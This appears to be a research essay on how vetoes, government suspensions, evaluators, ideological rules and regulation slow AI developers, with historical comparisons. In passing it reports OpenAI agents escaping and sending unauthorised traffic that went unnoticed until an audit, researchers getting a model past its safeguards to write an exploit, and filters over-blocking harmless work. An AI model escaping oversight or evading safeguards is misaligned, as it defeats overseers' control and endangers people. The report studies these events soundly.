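A veto can also lead developers to drop projects before submitting them for review. Suppose a project costs $85 million and would earn $100 million if the reviewer allowed it. With a 10% chance of a final refusal, the expected earnings are $90 million and the developer goes ahead. With a 20% chance, they are $80 million and the developer drops the project. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure a veto's effect, because it misses projects that were never submitted. If the abandoned project was dangerous, stopping it is what the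 veto was meant to do.

Investors may also pay less for a company whose products an outsider can switch off. Under Gan's square-root rule, a developer that raised 5% less money and therefore had 5% fewer chips would do research about 2.5% more slowly for as long as the shortage lasted. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 affected Anthropic's value. When the government relented, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to nearly $720 billion, while its median valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, not prices that anyone paid, but they suggest that investors see a veto mainly as a small chance of a very bad outcome.

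### Vetoes written into company structures

DeepMind made an early attempt to obtain this kind of protection. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a separate legal structure, because they didn't think a single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups. The proposed structure never took effect, so the case provides no evidence of how it would have affected DeepMind's speed. The failed talks do show how hard it is to obtain such a veto after a sale, when the owner who would have to grant it also pays for the computers.

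OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal power over the company and used it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

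An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore a poor test of a safety veto, and even if all work had stopped for those four days, OpenAI would have lost only about 0.15 index points. It better shows how hard such a power is to use. The directors could vote to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff and its investors' money. Directors who remember November 2023 may hesitate to refuse anything that staff and investors both badly want. If so, a veto would slow the developer less and be less useful to everyone else.

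When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial company became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

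Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether to release, on the advice of an internal group.

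The committee does not appear to have caused either of OpenAI's known interruptions in 2026. The White House asked for the delay to GPT-5.6, and the summer's training pause followed the escape of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said one of the models involved in the escape was an internal research prototype it never meant to release (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A power to halt releases would not have stopped that model, although the committee might have demanded tighter procedures beforehand.

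### How much the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

Anthropic's trust has more formal power over the company's board, but less obvious power over any particular model. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. By October 2026 they were entitled to elect four of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, points out that one of those four seats had been empty since May. That left the trust's three directors and three others, with a tie-breaking vote for the chief executive, so the trust could not outvote management during those months despite its right to elect a majority.

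Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the trust kept its right to fill four of the seven board seats. The co-founders' special share lets them fill the other three. The trust's control over one of its four seats is limited. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a committee of the board can object when the trust appoints one designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, and can put the matter to a vote of employees. This gives employees much less power than the board seats that some countries guarantee to workers. But if the employees side with the founders, the trust fully controls only three seats, so Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it.

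Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. The trust would mostly have to do so indirectly, by persuading its directors to act or by replacing them. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that the trust has time to do either. The rules on releasing models are less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

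Anthropic's trust acts through the directors it chooses, so it is unlikely to stop anything within days. It probably delays the company very little, since no model has to wait for the trustees' signature, and any effect on speed would come through those directors. The trustees in late October were a global health specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's managers announced the company's 2026 pauses, and there is no public sign that the trust forced any of them.

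### The government steps in

The US government's interventions in mid-2026 come closer than any of these structures to testing whether the power to stop developers slows them down, because the government used that power against the two leading developers on known dates.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
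| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic switches both off | |
| 25 June | | News emerges that the White House wants a limited release |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | OpenAI opens a preview to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on Fable 5 | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
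| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model generally |

The order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether in another country, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off access for everyone.

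*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

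Both grounds were open to challenge. If Commerce was treating the model itself as controlled technology, and not just its weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend Commerce's authority to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought Commerce lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. None of this delayed the order. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying, so a government can stop a developer for weeks on a legal theory that no court has examined.

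Two White House offices asked OpenAI to start the release of GPT-5.6 with approved partners, but did not order it to. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a scheme in which companies could volunteer new models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026), but the scheme did not yet exist when the offices made their request. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, while saying that this should not become the long-term default. It could in theory have refused, but its main rival had just lost a product overnight. Politis, in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, relays a report that the Commerce Department approved the general release after further tests, so the voluntary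 arrangement gave the government something close to a veto.

### What the suspensions did to development

Customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days for general access to GPT-5.6. If all development had stopped for those periods, Fable 5's developer would have lost about 0.7 index points and OpenAI about 0.5. But neither intervention stopped training, and OpenAI was clearly working on later models in the meantime. Its research prototype, already more capable than GPT-5.6, was involved in the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July.

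The order to Anthropic did affect the company's research, because it covered foreign employees, who couldn't use Mythos 5 until they got an exemption on 26 June. Even if Anthropic had kept the model from all its researchers for those 14 days, it would have lost no more progress than in one round of its later trial, or about 1.3 days' worth if the model made research 10% faster. If only the foreign employees went without it, the loss was smaller.

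The fix also took staff time. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic added a stricter classifier that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. The whole process took under three weeks, much less than the six weeks of rework in the invented example. Anthropic said the fix added little safety, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

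Anthropic's promises to the government may slow it more than the suspension. It offered earlier access to new models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It didn't publish the size of that allocation. If research uses half of Anthropic's computing power, and the allocation took 1% of the total entirely from that half, research would run about 1% slower. After roughly four months, the delay would exceed the 1.3 days estimated for the loss of Mythos 5. Early access might save some of that time by preventing another recall.

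In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but it objected to the standard behind this directive. Every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, and Anthropic argued that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. Under that standard, the chance of refusal in the formula for average delay would be close to 100%, and rework would not lower it.

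### Did rivals gain?

OpenAI had the best chance to profit from Fable 5's absence, but it had little time to do so. For two weeks the government restricted Anthropic but not OpenAI. OpenAI's general customers had GPT-5.5 then, and Anthropic could still sell its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The government then held back GPT-5.6 too, and OpenAI released it to everyone eight days after Fable 5 returned.

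The two models then competed much as they would have in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), early testers disagreed about which was better, and some found Fable more intelligent but GPT-5.6 more reliable for everyday tasks. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, released updated models the same week. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that Fable's return had restored the status quo among leading models.

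The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so Anthropic's weak third quarter doesn't by itself show that OpenAI gained customers for longer. The suspension could have hurt third-quarter sales only if customers left and stayed away. Mowshowitz gives other reasons for Anthropic's difficulties, including the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, and Fable's data retention rules. Anthropic chose to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to break the safeguards, and it acknowledged that this hurt it with customers. If Mowshowitz is right, this self-imposed safeguard did more commercial damage than the government's order.

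Foreign competitors may have gained more. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected some customers abroad to move gradually to home-grown models. French politicians called the shutdown a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These predictions and appeals came within days of the order and don't show that customers left. But the effect could last much longer than the 19-day outage, because a foreign hospital or bank that fears another sudden order has a reason to avoid American models.

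Two weeks after restricting Anthropic, the government restricted OpenAI for having a model of similar capability, so the interventions were less selective than they first appeared. Some observers had suspected that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. A veto that applies above a capability threshold is close to a common rule for the developers that have reached it, but it leaves those just below it, and developers in China, free to catch up. In the summer of 2026, two close rivals each lost a few weeks of sales without an obvious change in their positions, but that doesn't show what would happen to a developer that faced a veto alone for a year.

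### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Most outsiders who examine AI developers have no power to stop them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes warning and auditing from stopping. Someone who warns depends on management to listen. An auditor can inspect the work and report on it, often after the training run has finished. Under the paper's definition, control exists only if identifiable people can detect a problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action in time, and are accountable for failing to do so.

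By that standard, embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a developer with much the same access as its employees, are auditors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with some, and Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, had called for similar steps across the industry. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race.

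An evaluator without a veto slows a developer down only a little, because review can run alongside development and the evaluator has no formal power to block a release. The evaluator does take up some staff time and may learn things the developer would prefer to keep secret. If evaluators can publish their findings, management could still choose to hold back a release because a damning report had made it too embarrassing.

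Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan lacks what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. As far as they can see, no AI laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. This overlooks the OpenAI Foundation's committee, unless the Foundation, a parent organisation that shares many of its directors with the company, counts as part of it. Even formal powers don't guarantee action. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

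A supervisor with powers of increasing severity might delay a developer less than an outsider who can only approve or refuse. In the invented example, a supervisor who works inside the company and finishes the review during training removes the 14-day wait, reducing the average delay to 8.4 days. If early questions also halve the chance of a refusal at the end, the average delay falls to 4.2 days. The Fable 5 order skipped the milder powers. Anthropic received a letter without specific details three days after launch. A question and two weeks' notice might have produced the same classifier without a recall.

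Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor they propose stop training runs above a certain size, releases above a certain level of capability, and AI agents that operate outside a sealed test environment. The powers over training runs and agents could slow development itself, unlike the power over releases. For now, they ask each developer only to publish who can stop what, how long each model took to build, and how long an independent team needed to check it. They don't ask any developer to accept the supervisor's powers alone.

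They argue that such openness would not slow anyone down, and point out that surgeons and pilots are no slower for signing forms. The comparison is weak, because a signature takes seconds and a serious review of a new model can take weeks. Checking can be slow even with full access. In their own account of the OpenAI escape, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

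How much a required check slows a developer also depends on how quickly models follow one another. If all other work stops during a 14-day review, the review takes up 11% of a four-month development cycle. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, the same review takes up 23%. A developer could then speed up the reviews, perhaps with AI, or run more of them during training. Otherwise the reviews would increasingly limit the pace of development, even if the reviewer approved every model.

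## Ideological restrictions on research and on AI models

A two-month review delays an AI model's release by two months, whether the regulator is worried that the model could help someone build a weapon or that its answers criticise the head of state. But a political or moral doctrine can restrict research in more ways than a safety review does. Governments have used such doctrines to rule out ideas that researchers wanted to study, exclude people from the work, and dictate what finished products may output. The effects have ranged from some extra paperwork to the loss of a science for sixteen years.

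### The Soviet ban on genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin supported, rejected the existence of genes and believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes the meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy, from 31 July to 7 August 1948, that made his view official doctrine. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their posts or rank. Officials destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost their mutant strains.

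Some geneticists returned to universities in the mid-1950s, but the field recovered properly only after October 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev, who had also backed Lysenko, fell from power. Between 1948 and 1964, biologists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA. No AI developer's pause or safeguard has caused a comparable loss.

The ban didn't cause all of the damage. The police had arrested and killed leading geneticists before 1948, and Nikolai Vavilov, who built the country's seed collection, died in prison in 1943. Practical breeding may have suffered less than theory, because some breeders, including one who had bred a rust-resistant wheat, kept using genetic methods while giving Lysenko the credit.

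Lysenko prevailed over the geneticists partly because he promised faster results. He offered new crop varieties in two to three years, compared with the geneticists' four to five. He also promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare when 700 to 800 was normal. So Stalin may not have thought he was giving up progress for the sake of doctrine. He also silenced the people who could have tested Lysenko's promises, which made it harder to find out how much the doctrine was slowing progress.

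### Did the atomic bomb save Soviet physics?

The Soviet education ministry and the Academy of Sciences planned a similar conference on physics, for 600 people, in March 1949, but it never took place. Its organisers had spent three months and 41 sessions preparing speeches, many of them against "idealism" in physics.

Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* gives the popular account, in which the meeting's organisers meant to reject relativity and quantum mechanics. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, then told Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who supervised it, what rejecting them would mean. Kowalski repeats a version that a Russian physicist heard from Kurchatov's deputy, in which Beria told Stalin about the conversation, which led to the meeting's cancellation. Borinskaya and colleagues also think only the military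 value of nuclear research prevented the meeting.

Kojevnikov (1996), a historian who worked through the party and academy archives, found no document supporting this story. He doubts it because nobody in Soviet politics could argue, even unofficially, that correct philosophy might harm physics, and because Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb. The party's secretariat postponed the meeting in April, and Kojevnikov found no evidence that Beria or Stalin was involved. He suspects that bureaucratic intrigue led to the postponement. Other historians have suggested that officials worried about secrecy, or that the defenders of modern physics had gained the upper hand in the preparatory sessions.

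The popular account may overstate what was at stake. The draft resolution attacked individual physicists and called for new journal editors and more money for universities, but Kojevnikov does not think it would have banned any theory. Pechenkin similarly concludes that the ideological campaigns did not greatly damage research in physics and chemistry, though they encouraged conformity and narrowed what people studied.

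The lack of a document is only weak evidence that no private warning was given. Kojevnikov himself notes that the critics left people on the bomb project alone. David Holloway, a historian of the project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Beria protected the project's Jewish scientists because they were useful. The bomb project therefore probably protected some physicists, whether or not it saved physics as a field.

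If governments spare the sciences they need for defence, AI should be fairly safe from this kind of ban. But the Soviet government also badly needed food after a postwar famine killed about two million people, and it still banned the science that could have improved its crops.

### Limits on public money for stem cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, because creating new ones destroyed embryos. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money.

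Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by comparing this field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American researchers had pioneered both in 1998, and the policy affected only stem cells. Furman and colleagues took 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted the later papers that cited them, in the United States and elsewhere. In simplified form, their estimate is a ratio of ratios:

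relative US output = (growth in US stem cell papers ÷ growth abroad) ÷ (growth in US RNA interference papers ÷ growth abroad)

Dividing by the figures for RNA interference removes the general shift of science away from the United States. The remaining shortfall in American follow-on papers, which is attributed to the policy, was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. If every year counts equally, American laboratories lost about 2.9 years' worth of follow-on papers in seven years.

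The written policy probably did not cause the whole drop in output. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a policy announced in August 2001 could hardly have halved that year's output. Furman and colleagues point to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election about what the new government would fund. The estimate also compares the United States with other countries, so research that moved abroad counts twice, as an American loss and a foreign gain.

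Rich universities found other funding, and the average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 research universities, compared with 46% at other American institutions. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, but it had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded. American scientists also worked with colleagues in less restrictive countries, and the output of these partnerships fell significantly only in 2001.

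The leading AI developers pay for their own research, so ideological conditions on public grants would hardly slow them directly. But those conditions could slow the universities that train the developers' future staff.

### Dismissing the researchers

On 7 April 1933, Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed political opponents and "non-Aryans", including anyone with one Jewish grandparent, from public service, which included the universities. 小野塚 (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, reports that 13% to 18% of researchers at German universities lost their jobs within about two years. Many had been better than average, several had won Nobel Prizes, and most soon emigrated. Some departments lost more than half their scholars and others lost none, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them.

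In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the output of established professors who stayed depended on the quality of their co-authors, who often worked elsewhere, and was unaffected by the loss of department colleagues. Doctoral students suffered more. They became less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and had worse job prospects, according to Clarivate's summary of his research.

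In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger also compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. The comparison probably understates how much losing equipment would harm an AI developer, which depends on its chips far more than a mathematics department depends on its rooms. But a developer can buy more chips, while it may never replace a leading researcher who also attracted and trained others.

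A country or company that expels researchers can lose its lead not only by slowing its own work but also by speeding up a rival's. Holloway recounts that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee scientists in Birmingham, calculated in 1940 that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. Their memorandum led to Britain's decision to build a bomb, and Britain shared its findings with the United States.

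The "German physics" movement did less harm than the law that removed people from their posts. Its leaders, the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, condemned relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish. Their allies won some posts, including the chair of theoretical physics in Munich in 1939. But the regime never banned either theory, and at a debate in Munich in November 1940 the movement's representatives accepted both as part of physics.

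Germany's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence that the movement held physics back. Holloway mentions that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, was unclear about how much uranium a bomb needed and perhaps not eager to build one, and that the German research community was divided.

### What Chinese developers must test and file

China's "core socialist values" rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly restrict the output of products offered to the public. A technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must test for, according to ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to regulators anywhere. Others concern China's political system and history, according to CSET's translation of the draft, *Basic Safety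 Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

The standard also requires at least 90% of a sample of answers to be free of the listed risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops developers from passing by making a model refuse everything political.

Preparing for the test takes a lot of work. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies must remove problematic material from their training data and update lists of sensitive keywords weekly, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies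 to align their models with socialist values*. Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies now help companies pass.

Scholars disagree about whether China's pre-launch process for AI models is a simple registration or a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Companies give officials test accounts before launch, and may have to retrain a model several times until the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is satisfied. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But the regulator can keep a product offline until it is satisfied, so it effectively has an external veto right.

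Approval typically takes two to four months, according to Longterm Wiki, a weak source but the only one available with an estimate. A developer that stopped all work for that long would fall 2.3 to 4.7 points behind the trend on the Epoch index, but it can train its next model during the review. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may also launch abroad first or sell to businesses.

The regulator's monthly approvals have risen. It registered 238 services in 2024, or about 20 a month, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex (2025) counted 93 from April to June 2025, or 31 a month. The rise could reflect more applications as well as quicker reviews, and the regulator doesn't publish how many applicants are still waiting.

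### Does censorship make a model less capable?

Training a model to refuse political questions could in principle make it worse at other tasks, as safety training did in some experiments. The ideal test would be to compare versions of the same model trained with and without political censorship, but no Chinese developer has published such a comparison.

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors, and reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning barely changed. This suggests that the refusals themselves were not limiting the model's performance. It doesn't show what the model would have learned from material that its developer had removed before training, because retraining on a limited set of topics would not restore that knowledge.

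Political training may also have side effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. The security firm CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and found serious weaknesses in 19% of its answers. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suspected that the model's political training was the cause but could not prove it.

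These flaws have not stopped other developers from using Chinese models. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) finds that Chinese models refuse sensitive questions, but it also describes the many new models that developers have built on them.

### Doctrine, chips or money

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A shortage of chips could explain the whole gap, though critics of China's rules can attribute it to ideological restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Gan's race model, a developer with half its rivals' research computing power would finish 4.1 months late, and one with a quarter would finish 8.6 months late.

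Money may matter too. Private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a wealthy investment fund backed him, so other Chinese developers might have answered differently.

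The timing also makes it unlikely that doctrine is the main cause. DeepSeek-R1 placed Chinese models at the global frontier in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), about a year and a half after the content rules took effect. Chinese developers might have done better without the rules, but if the rules were a heavy burden, the gap should have grown. Mistral, the leading French developer, has not kept up with the best Chinese models even though it has never had to pass a political test.

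Comparing how far Chinese models trail in different subjects would be more informative. Political censorship should hurt performance most in history and law and least in mathematics, while a shortage of chips should hurt it in almost every subject. If Chinese models trail by about as much in mathematics as in history, censorship is probably not the cause.

China's content rules therefore seem to hinder domestic releases but slow development only slightly. They might do much more harm if officials began to decide which research methods or researchers were acceptable, as the Soviet and Nazi governments did.

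### Washington's order against "woke AI"

The United States adopted a narrower rule on model output. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favouring doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay for the system's removal.

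The order applies only to what the government buys, so companies can still sell other versions to the public. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing, for example, a model's system prompt and test results. The order is therefore much less demanding than China's rules, which bar companies from offering unapproved products to the public.

No developer has published what compliance cost, but the tests appear to take little time. In November 2025, Anthropic described a test of political even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. A company that serves millions of people could run that many requests in minutes. Changing a model's behaviour takes more work, but Anthropic said it had been training its models for even-handedness since early 2024, so the order can't be the reason for all of that work.

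A supplier that refuses could lose, at most, its federal business. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with leading developers were worth up to $200 million each, about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. Losing such a contract would not slow research much unless the government also punished the company in other ways.

The order cites an episode in which a company's own political preferences harmed it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures with the wrong race or sex, because Google had tuned it to show a diverse range of people. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people and didn't begin restoring it until late August, and then only for some paying users. Customers lost one feature for six months while Google went on releasing better models, so the mistake damaged the company's reputation far more than it slowed development.

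### Can safety rules be ideological?

Some critics consider AI safety itself a doctrine. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the fear that AI will kill everyone is unscientific, and asked what evidence would disprove it. The Pentagon has complained, partly on the same grounds, about suppliers that limit how it may use their models.

The critics have a point, because measurements can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards without compelling evidence that the risk was high, and a developer with different values might have released the same model without them. "Safety" can also be defined to include offensive opinions or disputed claims, and a company's staff may then enforce their own politics without noticing.

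Defenders of safety rules can reply that caution about an uncertain danger is not a doctrine if evidence can change the rule. Anthropic, for example, made Fable 5's biology filters more precise within about two months, after they had blocked too much harmless work. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Lysenko's failures did not end the ban on genetics. A conditional pause rule also depends on evidence, because it states in advance which test result would trigger a pause. This at least partly answers Andreessen.

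A rule's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether it is ideological. Lysenko, whose campaign suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union, claimed to be feeding the country. A better test is whether people can safely produce evidence against the rule, and whether the rule changes when they do. Filters that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons do fairly well on this test, because developers can count both the attacks the filters stop and the harmless requests they block. A ban on criticising a political party does badly. A pause in AI development that begins at a threshold nobody can measure falls between the two, and its supporters need to say what evidence would end it.

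An unnecessary filter uses the same computing power whether it is meant to block information about weapons or to block opinions. The filter on opinions is likely to last longer, because engineers can remove a safeguard that turns out to be useless but may be punished for saying that a filter required by doctrine is useless.

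## Statistical studies of regulated firms and cost estimates for AI laws

Most rules that bind companies are less drastic than a ban on genetics. They require firms to consult their workers, protect customers' data or file reports, and they apply to so many firms that economists can estimate what would have happened without them. There are too few leading AI developers for that kind of study, but research on other firms gives an idea of how much an ordinary regulation reduces innovation and which firms it affects most.

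### French firms that stay below 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to estimate how such duties affect invention. It compared French firms with each other rather than with firms in a less regulated country, because countries differ in many other ways. A French firm with 48 employees is much like one with 42, except that its next success could bring it under the rules, so it has more reason to hold back if the rules discourage invention.

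The study follows 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Each had between 10 and 100 employees when it entered the data, and only 4,084 filed a patent. The share of firms with patents rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, then rises again more slowly.

The dip could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their products grew for reasons outside their control. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it is hard to think of a reason other than regulation why firms of exactly that size would respond less.

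To estimate the loss for the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax at rate τ on the profits of firms above the threshold. They compare how steeply patents rise with size on either side of it:

slope above ÷ slope below = (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

Here η describes how quickly research costs rise as a firm tries to invent more. Earlier research suggests that η is 1.5, and the measured ratio of slopes is 0.949. So (1 − τ)² = 0.949, and the rules act like a tax of about 2.6%. In the model, that tax reduces innovation by 5.7% and lowers annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. If an AI developer improving at the Epoch index's trend rate lost 5.7% of its progress, it would fall behind by 0.8 points a year, as if it closed for three weeks every year.

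The step from the threshold to the whole economy is the weakest. The two slopes, 1.80 and 1.71, differ by less than the standard error of the difference, so this comparison alone can't rule out a tax of zero. When Aghion and colleagues let the slopes vary within their margins of error, the middle half of their results ranges from a 1.0% to a 10.5% loss. Setting η at 2, which other researchers have used, cuts the main estimate to 2.9%. But two different methods give a tax of about 6% on exporting manufacturers and an innovation loss of 14% to 15%. These firms invent more than most, so the average may understate the effect on highly inventive companies. None of these figures includes the benefits of the rules, such as greater trust between workers and employers.

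The rules seem to have discouraged only minor inventions. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect on the 10% of patents that later patents cited most, but a clear effect on the other 90%. A firm that expects higher costs once it crosses the threshold has little reason to pursue an invention that would take it from 49 employees to 51, but may still pursue one that would double its size. Allowing for this difference lowers the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because Griffith and Macartney compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found that strict employment protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. AI models improve through both kinds, so it's unclear which result would matter more for a developer.

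### Workers on German company boards

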